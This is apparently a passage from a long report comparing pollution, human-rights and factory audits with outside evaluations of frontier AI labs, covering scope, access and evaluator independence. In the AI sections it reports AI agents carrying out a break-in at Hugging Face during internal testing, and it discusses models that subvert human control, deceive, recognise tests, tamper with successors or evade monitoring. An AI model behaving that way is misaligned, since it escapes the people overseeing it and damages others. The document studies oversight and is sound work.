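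The experiment also lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the effect might fade, for instance if the people doing the backchecks began to collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per plant against costs of $1,300, but the benefit estimate depends on the effect lasting and on rough assumptions about the harm pollution does.

### What governments kept

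The board's leadership approved the reforms in 2012, but changing a court-ordered scheme required the court's approval, which took until 2015. Software now assigns the auditors at random, so neither plants nor officials can choose them. The fee is fixed, but according to J-PAL, the plants pay it.

The backchecks fared worse. In January 2015 the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, EPIC, announced that the new guidelines required someone to double-check auditors' work. Four years later, officials were still reading through the reports themselves and no one was repeating measurements at the plants, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which had helped fund the experiment. A former official told 3ie that the board had adopted only the practicable suggestions. The brief suggests that staff, money and the influence of existing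 auditors may have stood in the way.

Gujarat thus adopted a different set of reforms from the one the economists tested. According to the inequality, random assignment should still have removed much of the reward for leniency, but auditors who skip the sampling have less to fear than they did during the experiment. The state also gave up the measurements that would show whether its reports are still accurate.

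Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar schemes but didn't adopt them. National rules followed in August 2025, when the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued the Environment Audit Rules. They require random assignment of auditors and leave fees to later guidelines. But another clause lets auditors take on audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company behind the project, and the rules don't explain how that fits with random assignment. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a critique by two law students, suggests that regulators review a random subset of audits and notes that the rules don't require anyone to publish the reports. In March 2026, the government named an agency to run the scheme. The agency's page, National Productivity Council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*, lists the application forms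 for auditors as still to come.

Some evidence for random assignment comes from outside pollution control. In *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, Vannutelli studied an Italian reform that assigned municipalities' auditors by random draw instead of letting local politicians appoint them. Budget surpluses and debt repayments improved. These results concern public finances rather than the accuracy of reports, but they make the Gujarat result less likely to be a special case.

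### What the AI version would look like

Under random assignment, someone other than the lab would draw the evaluator from a list. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) proposes a similar arrangement, with early access for a group of outside auditors whom the model's developer did not select. Each speciality would need its own list because a virology group can't replace a cyber group, and this would make the shortage of evaluators worse. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's affairs, as they surely would with a lab. A three-year random assignment would allow for that learning without letting the lab decide on renewal, but it would also give the familiarity seen in factory audits more time to develop.

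A public body could also appoint the auditor itself. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) would reserve critical audits for public or publicly appointed auditors and let private auditors handle high-volume work that needs no sensitive information. Tests of frontier models for dangerous capabilities are few and often need a great deal of sensitive information, so they would go to the public or publicly appointed auditors.

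A lab must be unable to refuse evaluation. Roughly three in ten plants in Gujarat filed no audit in a given year, although they could be closed for it, and the researchers suspect that under the old rules these included especially dirty plants. A lab that admits evaluators voluntarily can opt out far more easily.

Paying evaluators from a pool is simpler. Labs could contribute to a fund that pays every evaluator by a published scale. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make evaluators less dependent on the labs. The scale would have to cover the full cost of a serious evaluation, including computing and the time needed to get a model's best performance. Otherwise evaluators would face the same pressure to cut corners as an auditor paid 24,000 rupees for work worth 40,000.

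To backcheck an evaluator that gave a model 1,000 biology tasks and reported the score, a second evaluator could repeat 200 of the tasks, chosen at random, on the same stored version of the model with the same tools. This is easier in one respect than in Gujarat, because a stored model does not change, whereas a plant's emissions could change between the audit and the check. The model's answers still vary from run to run, but averaging over many tasks would remove most of that noise, much as averaging over pollutants did for the auditors' scores.

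Such a check would catch invented results and careless scoring. It would miss an evaluator who chose tasks too easy to reveal a dangerous ability, or who spent a day trying to draw one out when a week would have found it, because repeating the same tasks in the same way reproduces the leniency. In Gujarat the pollutants, sampling points and legal limit were all fixed in advance, which left auditors little room for leniency except in the number they reported. AI evaluators, by contrast, use much of their judgement in deciding what to measure.

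The second evaluator could use its own methods instead. If it gets the model to do something the first report said the model couldn't do, the first report was wrong. If it fails too, that is only weak evidence that the first report was right, because both teams may have missed the same thing. A wrong report also isn't necessarily dishonest, since the first team may have had less skill or less time.

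That uncertainty weakens the deterrent. If a check wrongly condemns an honest evaluator with probability a, lying adds only (q − a)L to the expected penalty, rather than qL. In the earlier example, a 30% chance of being caught cost a liar 15,000 on average, which outweighed the 10,000 of future business. If honest evaluators face a 15% chance of the same penalty, the difference falls to 7,500, and lying pays again. More checking doesn't help much if it raises both chances together. A regulator would probably have to reserve heavy penalties for fabrication or for a consistent bias in one direction across many evaluations, and few AI evaluators have done enough evaluations for such a pattern to show.

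Paying auditors for accuracy is the hardest part to copy. In Gujarat, the bonus rewarded auditors whose readings matched an independent physical measurement. Where no such measurement exists, it would reward agreement with another evaluator, and two teams that share the same assumptions could earn it while both being wrong. The bonus could work for narrow questions with checkable answers, such as whether a model can complete a given cyber attack in a test network, but not for an overall judgement that a model's risk is acceptable.

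The size of the improvement probably won't carry over either. Before the experiment, auditors in Gujarat often made up their readings, and much of the gain came from getting them to take measurements at all. There is no public evidence that AI evaluators invent results on anything like that scale. The more likely problem is that their judgement favours the labs that pay them. Random assignment and pooled pay would still remove a reason for that bias, and neither depends on physical measurements, but without a reliable backcheck it would be hard to measure how much they had helped.

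## Setting the scope

Gujarat's rules fixed what auditors had to measure, but in most commissioned assessments the client and the evaluator decide this between them. The evaluator can then do all the agreed work, report it accurately, and still leave readers with a false impression of the risk if the danger lies outside the agreed scope.

A rough calculation shows how much the scope can matter. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company has one serious problem, which is equally likely to be inside or outside the scope. The evaluator catches 90% of problems inside the scope, and this time finds nothing. A reader who thinks the evaluator looked everywhere would estimate the remaining chance of a problem at about 2%, but it is actually 12%. A perfect evaluator would only lower it to 11%, because nearly all the remaining risk is outside the scope.

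The parties first decide which activities to examine, such as one factory or a whole supply chain, and which harms to consider. They also choose a period, which may begin before or after the events that worry people. Finally, they decide whether the evaluator may judge the client's own decisions and the way it makes money, or only the misdeeds of suppliers, customers and users. Clients have most reason to resist questions about their business model, because changing it costs far more than writing a new policy.

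### Facebook in Myanmar

Facebook spread quickly through Myanmar after 2013, as military rule eased, and for most people there it became the internet. Officials and some prominent Buddhist monks used it to stir up hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. More than 650,000 Rohingya fled after soldiers burned villages and killed and raped people. United Nations investigators recommended prosecuting the military for genocide, and cited Facebook posts at length.

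Facebook hired the consultancy BSR to assess its presence in Myanmar. For the resulting report, *Facebook in Myanmar* (2018), BSR staff worked from May to September 2018, visited the country twice, consulted about 60 people and interviewed Facebook employees. Facebook paid for the work and commented on the draft, but BSR kept editorial control. To decide which harms to cover, BSR started with all the rights in the main international treaties and settled on seven priorities, from physical security to access to culture.

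BSR also said that it was not assessing Facebook worldwide, investigating violations in Myanmar or carrying out an audit. It read many of Facebook's policies, but its scope of work did not allow conclusions about how completely or effectively the company applied them.

As a result, BSR could not conclude whether Facebook was enforcing its own rules against incitement, which is what most readers would have wanted to know, even though it could advise Facebook to bring its #SheMeansBusiness programme to Myanmar and to look for new products that would speed up the digital economy.

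Latonero and Agarwal (2021), in *Human Rights Impact Assessments for AI*, argue that BSR also missed the most important part of the product: News Feed, the system that determines which posts each user sees. News Feed favours posts likely to hold attention, which helps Facebook sell advertising but can also spread sensational falsehoods. BSR mentions the ranking when it lists Facebook's products, and it recommends research into how hate speech spreads. But according to Latonero and Agarwal, BSR never discusses how the ranking affected people's rights.

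They also object that BSR left out the decades of state persecution of the Rohingya, which they think any assessment in Myanmar should start from. BSR told readers that it would not repeat the thorough accounts already available and pointed to several, including the UN's. That is a fair way to save space, but it doesn't address the complaint that nobody connected this history to Facebook's decision to run News Feed in Myanmar.

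The choice of period mattered too. Latonero and Agarwal think that an assessment before Facebook entered the market would have shown the danger. Local activists travelled to Facebook's headquarters several times between 2015 and 2017 to warn the company, and compared the posts to the radio broadcasts that incited killings in Rwanda. BSR's stated aims were to identify impacts, recommend an action plan and build up the staff's ability to manage human rights. None of these required it to establish who at Facebook had heard the warnings and why they did so little. (Latonero and Agarwal are themselves loose about dates. They write that Facebook commissioned the assessment after the UN investigators had found genocide, but BSR began in May 2018 and the investigators published in August. The criticism doesn't depend on this.)

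BSR's omissions probably also affected its verdict. The UN's Guiding Principles distinguish between companies that cause a harm, contribute to it, or are merely linked to it through others, and a company's duties depend on its category. According to Latonero and Agarwal, BSR concluded that Facebook had neither caused nor contributed to the harms. If an evaluator doesn't examine the ranking of posts, the remaining possible causes are the people who wrote them and a public with little experience of the internet, so "linked" is the natural conclusion.

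In Warofka (2018), *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*, Facebook itself reported BSR's conclusion that the company had not done enough before 2018 to stop people using the platform to incite violence. This criticism was easy for Facebook to accept, because the remedy was more moderators and better enforcement, and the company could add that BSR thought it was now taking the right steps. The legal site Lawfare found that BSR stressed the good Facebook did in Myanmar and somewhat played down the company's responsibility for harm. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) argued that the assessment sidestepped the difficult questions the UN investigators had raised.

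Latonero and Agarwal describe BSR's method as standard and think the work lacked the technical expertise to assess an algorithm. An evaluator whose experience is with mines and clothing factories may not think to ask about ranking. The critics don't show that Facebook told BSR to exclude News Feed. Facebook's later assessment in India also reached no conclusion on accusations of biased moderation.

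### The Rana Plaza audits

On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building outside Dhaka in Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. The owner had added upper floors without proper permission and let factories fill the building with heavy machinery, though it was meant for shops and offices. Large cracks appeared the day before the collapse. A bank on a lower floor sent its staff home, while factory managers ordered theirs back to work.

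Auditors had visited factories in the building before it collapsed. The German firm TÜV Rheinland audited one of them, Phantom Apparels, in 2012 against the code of the Business Social Compliance Initiative, a scheme run by European retailers. The French firm Bureau Veritas audited the New Wave factories for the Canadian retailer Loblaw. After the collapse, both firms said that clients had hired them for social audits, which did not cover the building's structure. Loblaw also said that its audits, like others in the industry, did not address building construction or integrity.

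This reply seems correct about the contracts. Survivors and relatives sued Loblaw and Bureau Veritas in Ontario, and the courts dismissed the case in 2017 and again on appeal in 2018, partly because Bureau Veritas had agreed only to a limited social audit. Social auditors aren't structural engineers, and it would have been reckless to let them certify a building after a day of checking payslips and fire exits.

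But the buyers had good reason to ask the question, because another garment factory in the same district, Spectrum, had collapsed in 2005 and killed 64 people. Audit codes covered health and safety, so a manager in Toronto who read a passable result under that heading would naturally assume that somebody had checked whether the building was likely to collapse.

The report on Phantom Apparels may have encouraged this assumption. According to the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, a legal organisation that helped bring complaints against TÜV Rheinland, the auditors described the building's construction quality as good. If so, they offered an opinion on something their firm later said was outside the job. That is worse than leaving the matter out, since a buyer who reads nothing about the structure may at least wonder about it. A sentence on the front page saying that nobody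 had checked the structure would have been easy to add, and might have led one of the buyers to send an engineer.

### Microsoft's two reviews

Microsoft published some limits of its first review of the Israeli military's use of its services, but the limits that turned out to matter were not among them.

In May 2025, after protests by its employees and reports in the press, Microsoft announced the results of an internal review and of further fact-finding by an outside firm it didn't name. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. Microsoft said they had found no evidence that anyone had used its Azure cloud or its AI products to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service. It added that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies'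 clouds.

In August *The Guardian*, with the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's surveillance agency, was storing a vast collection of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure. Within ten days Microsoft announced a new review by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the story, including the Israeli defense ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft cut off a unit of the ministry from some of those services.

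The limits published in May don't explain why the earlier reviewers found nothing. Microsoft had excluded only private servers and other companies' clouds, and *The Guardian* reported that the recordings were on Microsoft's own cloud. Smith said the lawyers had not looked at the customer's content and had worked from Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and emails. Many of those records presumably existed in May.

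The biggest known difference is the question the reviewers were asked. "Has anyone used our technology to harm people?" is so broad that a reviewer would hardly know where to start, and one who is thinking about air strikes may not count a store of intercepted calls as harm. An accountant can help to answer "Is this unit keeping intercepted calls in this data centre?" Journalists had to supply that precise question, which suggests that a broad remit does not guarantee that a review will find the most important problem.

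### Testing a model and assessing a company

For AI labs, it matters a lot whether the evaluator examines a finished model or the company that builds and uses it. Most outside work so far has examined the model. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final version of the model, a second version without the usual guardrails, and the model's unedited reasoning. It then tested the model on software tasks. OpenAI also sent METR updated answers to a questionnaire from METR's pilot Frontier Risk Report, which provided some information about the company, though in OpenAI's own words.

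A test of a model's final version can show what the model can do for anyone who gets hold of it, but not what the lab was doing with it, or with earlier versions, in the months before. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points to the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during internal testing. The break-in happened well before there was a final version to evaluate, so even the most careful test of that version would have come too late.

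Apollo Research also gives more general reasons. A model that secretly worked against its developers could do some of its worst damage inside the lab, such as by tampering with its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the lab's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place models run and what staff do when an alarm goes off. Testers with access only to the model can't examine any of that.

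This argument strongly supports adding company-wide assessments, but it gives little reason to drop release tests. The released model and its safeguards are the right things to test for the risk that a stranger will use the model to make a pathogen, and the lab's internal monitoring is mostly irrelevant to that risk. A lab that used its embedded evaluators to justify less thorough release tests would be replacing one gap in its evaluations with another.

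*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes a minimum scope for work inside a lab. Evaluators would check whether monitoring covers the important activity of the lab's own AI agents, whether staff follow up on alarms, and whether agents can get around their restrictions. They would also look for deception and similar behaviour throughout a model's life, not only in the version that goes on sale. The paper would later extend the scope to the protection of model weights and any promises labs make about slowing down.

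No lab has yet hosted anything that broad. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents. In the summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in.

### The questions in OpenAI's pilot

In September 2026 OpenAI published an ambitious list of what it wanted outside assessors to examine (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The first area was the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is managing an activity's risks adequately. Assessors would check whether the evidence held up and whether training rewarded deception, with different groups covering training, testing, internal use and public release. OpenAI also wanted them to test whether its safeguards could withstand users' attempts to bypass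 them, and whether they stopped the model from giving meaningful help with cyber and biological attacks.

One question on the list was whether OpenAI's team had followed the conditions in the safety case. BSR could not settle the same kind of question about Facebook's policies.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot that covered a smaller area. Mowshowitz quotes much of the announcement, and Transluce has published its own account of its task.

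| Evaluator | Assigned subject |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether hard tests can provoke such behaviour, whether models have tried it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; later, under a preliminary agreement, its monitoring |
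| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and gaming of instructions |

These are serious questions, and several could produce answers unwelcome to OpenAI. They all concern whether models misbehave and whether OpenAI would notice. They don't cover misuse by the public, which OpenAI leaves to other work, such as the tests it commissions before a release. They also don't directly address whether staff kept to the conditions of a safety case, although Transluce will see safety case documents.

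METR has the most freedom of the four. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that METR would set its own priorities and could change its searches and experiments as it went, looking among other things for failures that OpenAI's tests had missed. It must work within agreed limits on access and resources, and within one selected run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Choosing the largest run is sensible because it leaves OpenAI less room to offer one it already knows to be free of problems. But METR's findings will apply to that run and shouldn't be generalised to everything OpenAI trains.

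METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* describes what METR would examine if it could choose. First, it would study a developer's internal incidents and whether training may be hiding signs of worse misalignment. Second, it would assess whether the developer's agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them. Third, it would measure how much AI is speeding up the developer's own research. OpenAI's two planned assessments with METR cover alignment and monitoring, which roughly match the first two topics, but neither covers the speed of research.

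That is a big omission. METR studied the question at Anthropic, and its report that AI was significantly speeding up the company's model development alarmed people in the field and prompted calls for new rules, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The question may have larger public consequences than any other that outsiders have recently studied inside a lab, and nobody in OpenAI's pilot is assigned to it. OpenAI may have left it out for an ordinary reason, such as limited staff time or a wish to start with the issues raised by the Hugging Face break-in.

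Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

### When a narrow scope is acceptable

Narrow scopes have advantages, and the record inside the labs so far tends to support them. The METR employee who spent three weeks on part of one monitoring system at Anthropic found several previously unknown weaknesses. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had six days for a much larger subject. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that the scale of the incident forced them to hand substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. An evaluator with a handful of staff can examine one subject properly but will do poor work if it has to cover ten. BSR, with seven groups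 of rights to cover, came closer to that second situation.

Most outsiders also lack the resources to repeat some of this work. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI deliberately trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, to see how far a malicious user could take it. Few groups outside the large labs have the equipment and skills to do that, so OpenAI asked outside experts only to review its methods and results. This was probably the best use of their time, but it meant they could only check how OpenAI had done the experiment, not independently confirm what it had found.

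A narrow question is useful because a wrong answer is easier to expose publicly. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building assessments around specific safety claims by the developer, which the evaluator tries to verify or refute. OpenAI's pilot with Apollo works this way. One of the claims is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and a single confirmed attempt would refute it. BSR's scope, "Facebook's presence in Myanmar", was a topic rather than a claim, so no finding could have refuted it.

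An evaluator who tests only a lab's claims can't test what the lab never claimed, so a lab that writes the claims also sets the scope. For example, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one section of Anthropic's argument about its own risks for METR, using only the lab's internal report. Such a review can expose a bad argument, but it is unlikely to uncover an incident that Anthropic forgot to mention.

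In a few lines at the top of the page, Jurkovic and colleagues state what the review rests on, that it was fairly lightweight, and that the reviewers lacked the access Anthropic has since promised to evaluators. Readers of those lines can tell that the review was not an inspection of the company. Any narrow assessment should at least come with a published statement of scope like this one, and the client should have to repeat that statement wherever it quotes the conclusion, since many people will read only the system card.

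Evaluators also need to publish what they left out, but the earlier cases suggest that a list drawn up by the parties is not enough. BSR's list of exclusions did not include News Feed's effects, and BSR had written that it considered all of Facebook's products. Microsoft listed its blind spots but missed something outside them. People tend to list the limits they have thought about. A better method is to start from somebody else's list of what matters, such as the three areas in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* or METR's own recommendations, and mark each item as examined, partly examined or not examined. Doing this for OpenAI's pilot would have disclosed that nobody was assessing how much AI speeds up the company's research.

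Even a good list will be out of date once the work begins, because evaluators find things they didn't expect. They should then be able to widen the scope, or at least tell the public that the client refused. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that a lab grant any request for further information unless it has a specific reason not to, which it should give the evaluator. Transluce's agreement leaves the decision to OpenAI, but Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. When Transluce publishes OpenAI's refusals, it will explain how they affected its conclusions. Apollo Research may also publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, and plans to list the questions it couldn't assess.

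The right to report refusals is probably the most useful of these protections relative to the burden it places on labs, since it asks little of an honest lab and is awkward for one with something to hide. It works only if evaluators keep making requests. A group that hopes to be hired again may drop a request it expects the lab to refuse, and that request then won't appear in any list of refusals.

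## Access to sites, staff and models

Even an evaluator with a broad scope needs the client's permission to visit sites, see records and interview staff. The evaluator may accurately describe everything it saw without knowing how much of it the client arranged beforehand.

### How factories prepare for audits

Social auditors usually compare the site, the paperwork and what the workers say. If the payroll shows eight-hour days and the workers say they go home at five, the auditor has some reason to believe both. But this works only if the sources are independent, and factory managers can influence all of them. If a manager falsifies the payroll and tells workers to repeat its figures, the two sources will appear to confirm each other.

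Factory managers often have time to hide problems before an audit. Human Rights Watch (2022), in *"Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal"*, criticises the use of audits for which factories know the exact date, or a window of some weeks, in advance. Managers can unlock a fire exit or clear a staircase in a day, and can rewrite months of records in a few weeks.

Transparentem, a nonprofit that investigates supply chains, collected accounts of such preparations at clothing factories in India, Malaysia and Myanmar for *Hidden Harm* (2021). Managers coached workers on what to tell auditors, falsified documents and kept some workers out of sight. Coaching works partly because auditors tend to interview workers at the factory, where supervisors can see who goes in. A worker who contradicts the official account risks losing her job, and the auditor leaves within a day or two.

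In 2006 *BusinessWeek* described how a Chinese pen maker, Ningbo Beifa, passed an audit for Walmart. Auditors had already caught it three times underpaying workers, and a fourth failure would have ended the relationship. According to a former manager, the company paid about $5,000 to a consultant, who advised it to create a second, convincing set of records and to keep workers with grievances away from the factory on the day of the audit. The manager said the company hadn't changed its practices. The threat of losing Walmart's orders was meant to make Beifa pay its workers properly, but it was cheaper to deceive the auditors.

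A clothing factory with too many orders may pass some of them to a workshop that the brand doesn't know about and no auditor visits. Even a truthful report on the factory then leaves out the workshop. After a fire killed more than 110 people at Tazreen Fashions in Bangladesh in November 2012, Walmart said that a supplier had sent work there without its permission.

Kuruvilla reports that nearly half of audits rested on unreliable or falsified information, which suggests that deception is common. This figure presumably excludes deception that went undetected.

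### The certificate at Ali Enterprises

Ali Enterprises ran a factory in Karachi, Pakistan, that made clothes mainly for the German discount chain KiK. In August 2012 the factory received a certificate under SA8000, a standard run by the nonprofit Social Accountability International that covers health and safety as well as wages, hours and child labour. The Italian firm RINA issued the certificate, and a local firm inspected the factory on RINA's behalf. About three weeks later, on 11 September, the factory burned down, killing more than 250 people. Many died because they couldn't get past locked exits and barred windows.

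Survivors told journalists that managers had known when inspectors were coming and had told workers what to say. KiK had also relied on its own audits. It said that auditors had found fire-safety problems at the factory in 2007 and had recorded them as fixed by the end of 2011.

In 2020 a Pakistani court convicted two men of starting the fire after the owners refused to pay extortion money. Arson would explain how the fire began, but not why so many people couldn't get out. RINA has denied responsibility for the deaths.

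Advance notice can explain only part of the failure. Managers could have unlocked the doors for the inspectors and locked them again the next day, but they could hardly have hidden the bars on the windows or the wooden mezzanine they had built without permission. The inspectors must have missed these, ignored them or thought they didn't matter. An unannounced visit by the same inspectors might have revealed the locked doors and still ended in a certificate.

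The certificate also did not show how little direct knowledge it was based on. A buyer in Germany who saw it was relying on RINA, which relied on a local firm, which relied on what managers showed it during an arranged visit.

### Volkswagen's audit in Xinjiang

Volkswagen and the Chinese state-owned carmaker SAIC ran a plant together in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang. The Chinese authorities have detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities there, and moved others into state labour programmes. By 2023 the plant no longer built cars, and its 197 employees mostly checked vehicles built elsewhere before delivery. Investors pressed Volkswagen to show that nobody at the plant was working under coercion.

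Volkswagen hired the consultancy of Markus Löning, a former human rights commissioner of the German government. The consultancy and lawyers from a Shenzhen firm inspected the site, read employment contracts and other documents, and interviewed 40 employees. In December 2023 Volkswagen announced that the audit had found no indications of forced labour among the plant's employees. The index company MSCI then lifted a warning that had kept some funds from holding Volkswagen's shares.

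Doubts arose almost at once, some from the consultancy itself. Löning told the *Financial Times* that the interviews could be dangerous for the workers, and that people who knew of something could not have said so. His firm's staff said publicly that nobody on the team except Löning and one colleague had taken part in the project or supported it.

In September 2024 the *Financial Times* and German media covered the confidential audit report, which the researcher Adrian Zenz had analysed. The Chinese lawyers had streamed the interviews live to their firm's head office in Shenzhen, so the workers could not count on confidentiality. Zenz said that the audit also fell short of SA8000, the standard it was supposedly based on, and that the questions avoided the most sensitive subjects. Volkswagen denied deceiving investors or the public. Two months later it announced the sale of the plant, citing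 economic reasons.

Employees were interviewed over a live video link to an office they had never seen, so any who knew of forced labour had good reason to keep quiet. Interviewing all 197 employees this way, instead of 40, would have added very little. If 20 of them had known, a random draw of 40 would have included at least one of the 20 more than 99% of the time.

Volkswagen wasn't solely responsible for these conditions. Earlier in 2023, Chinese police had raided the Beijing office of Mintz, an American firm that investigates companies for investors, and detained local staff. No contract between Volkswagen and Löning could have protected a worker from the state. In 2020 several large audit firms, including RINA, said they would stop doing labour audits in Xinjiang. Even after doing the audit, Löning and Volkswagen could have described the result as inconclusive. By announcing that the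 audit had found no indications of forced labour, Volkswagen let readers treat the workers' silence as evidence that there was none.

### What each kind of access shows

AI evaluators face a similar problem, since the lab owns the models, keeps the records and employs most of the people who understand them. Different kinds of access answer different questions:

| Access | What an evaluator can learn | What may stay hidden |
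|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What an ordinary user can get from the product | Whether a refusal reflects ignorance or a safeguard |
| Model with safeguards removed | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards or stole it | How the model behaves when the lab's own staff use it |
| Raw reasoning, the text a model writes before it answers | Whether the model considered deceiving the user or gaming the task | Anything that affected the answer but doesn't appear in the text |
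| Training records | What behaviour the training rewarded, and when a problem first appeared | What the staff made of it |
| Internal documents | What the lab knew and decided | What nobody wrote down, or what the lab didn't hand over |
| Staff | Which records are misleading, and where else to look | Anything people are afraid to say |

A model's raw reasoning is valuable because it can reveal problems that the final answer may not show. A model that recognises a test is like a coached worker. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes covert harmful behaviour increasing when researchers remove that awareness. An evaluator's independence does not solve this validity problem by itself.

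Outsiders have gradually gained more kinds of access. OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints of GPT-5, which are versions saved before the model was finished. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report using non-public evidence: existing internal documents (some unredacted), written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. The evidence for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) included five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of its report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In both reviews, METR tried to mark the conclusions that rested on non-public evidence so readers could tell which ones they had to take on trust.

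METR could use the five passages missing from the public report to check whether the report misled by omission. Written answers are weaker evidence because the lab composes them and an evaluator must suspect something before asking about it. An evaluator that can search the lab's files may find a problem that nobody would have mentioned.

It also matters who chooses the records. Suppose a model tries to deceive someone in one of every thousand conversations. An evaluator that reads 3,000 conversations drawn at random has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt. If the lab picks the 3,000, the evaluator can't calculate that chance, even if the lab picked honestly, because conversations chosen for being typical or easy to read may leave out the strange ones. The evaluator would do better with 300 conversations drawn at random. Its chance of seeing an attempt would be only about 26%,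 but if it saw none, it could calculate how strong that evidence was.

### "Employee-like" access in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. Apollo Research welcomed the commitments but warned that without the necessary access or enough resources, embedded evaluations "may not amount to much".

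Anthropic acted first, giving METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems for safety reviews in October (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). In November, METR reported on the speed of Anthropic's research, which nobody could assess by testing a finished model.

"Employee-level" access is an imprecise standard, since a lab's accountants can't open its model weights and its engineers can't read the board's papers. But most employees can look through shared files, follow discussions and message a colleague without explaining why. An evaluator with the same freedom can follow a lead the day it appears, whereas having to request each new document takes time and shows the lab what the evaluator is looking for.

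In OpenAI's pilot, Transluce gets six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of OpenAI's models, including at least one that is for internal use only. Its staff can read the models' raw reasoning, selected alignment tests and safety-case documents, and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and test runs. They can also run some of their own tools and tests. They can ask for anything else they need, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce says this access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

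Apollo gets four months and a wider range of material, under what it calls "scoped rules of access". Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's description of the first stage, in which Apollo would receive selected public and unreleased models, as well as checkpoints from training. It would also see relevant training data, test results, records of how OpenAI had intervened in training, and the behaviour that OpenAI's monitoring systems had flagged. OpenAI would provide computing power and researchers who could explain the context.

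This is far more than outsiders could see a year earlier. For example, it would let Apollo compare what a model did with what the training had rewarded. But the words "selected" and "relevant" leave the choice with OpenAI, which could share a lot or very little.

Access to people is more restricted. Apollo can talk to employees on a list OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none had access to the company's internal Slack. She thinks interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots".

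Access to Slack would be especially useful for checking a lab's official account. A lab may claim in its safety case that staff investigate every alarm, and evaluators could check this against the messages staff sent on the night of an alarm. Slack also contains private matters, legal advice and trade secrets, so OpenAI has reason not to give visitors access to all of it. OpenAI could address most of this concern by letting evaluators search only the channels where staff discuss training runs and incidents.

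OpenAI again argues that no standards exist yet and that its relationships with evaluators will deepen. It also told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was already giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

The reply is partly fair, because nobody had settled how many outsiders a lab should host or what they should have access to, and starting small is a reasonable way to find out. Mowshowitz also gives OpenAI credit for voluntarily hosting credible evaluators. But the lack of a standard doesn't explain the gap between the pilot and Altman's promise, because Altman himself had set the standard as what an employee can see.

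### Apollo's dispute with OpenAI

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public over whether the pilot would provide even the access OpenAI had announced. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access the company had intended to give. Chen said OpenAI was disappointed at an attempt to influence its decision while talks continued.

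Both men could be right if OpenAI meant to start with a small part and add more later. Even then, a slow start leaves less time for testing in a four-month project. Examining one part of one model's training might show whether that part rewarded subversion, but not whether models had attempted subversion during internal use, which is another of the claims Apollo is supposed to test. Nightingale likewise concluded in a memo that the access was not enough to assess the claims OpenAI had assigned.

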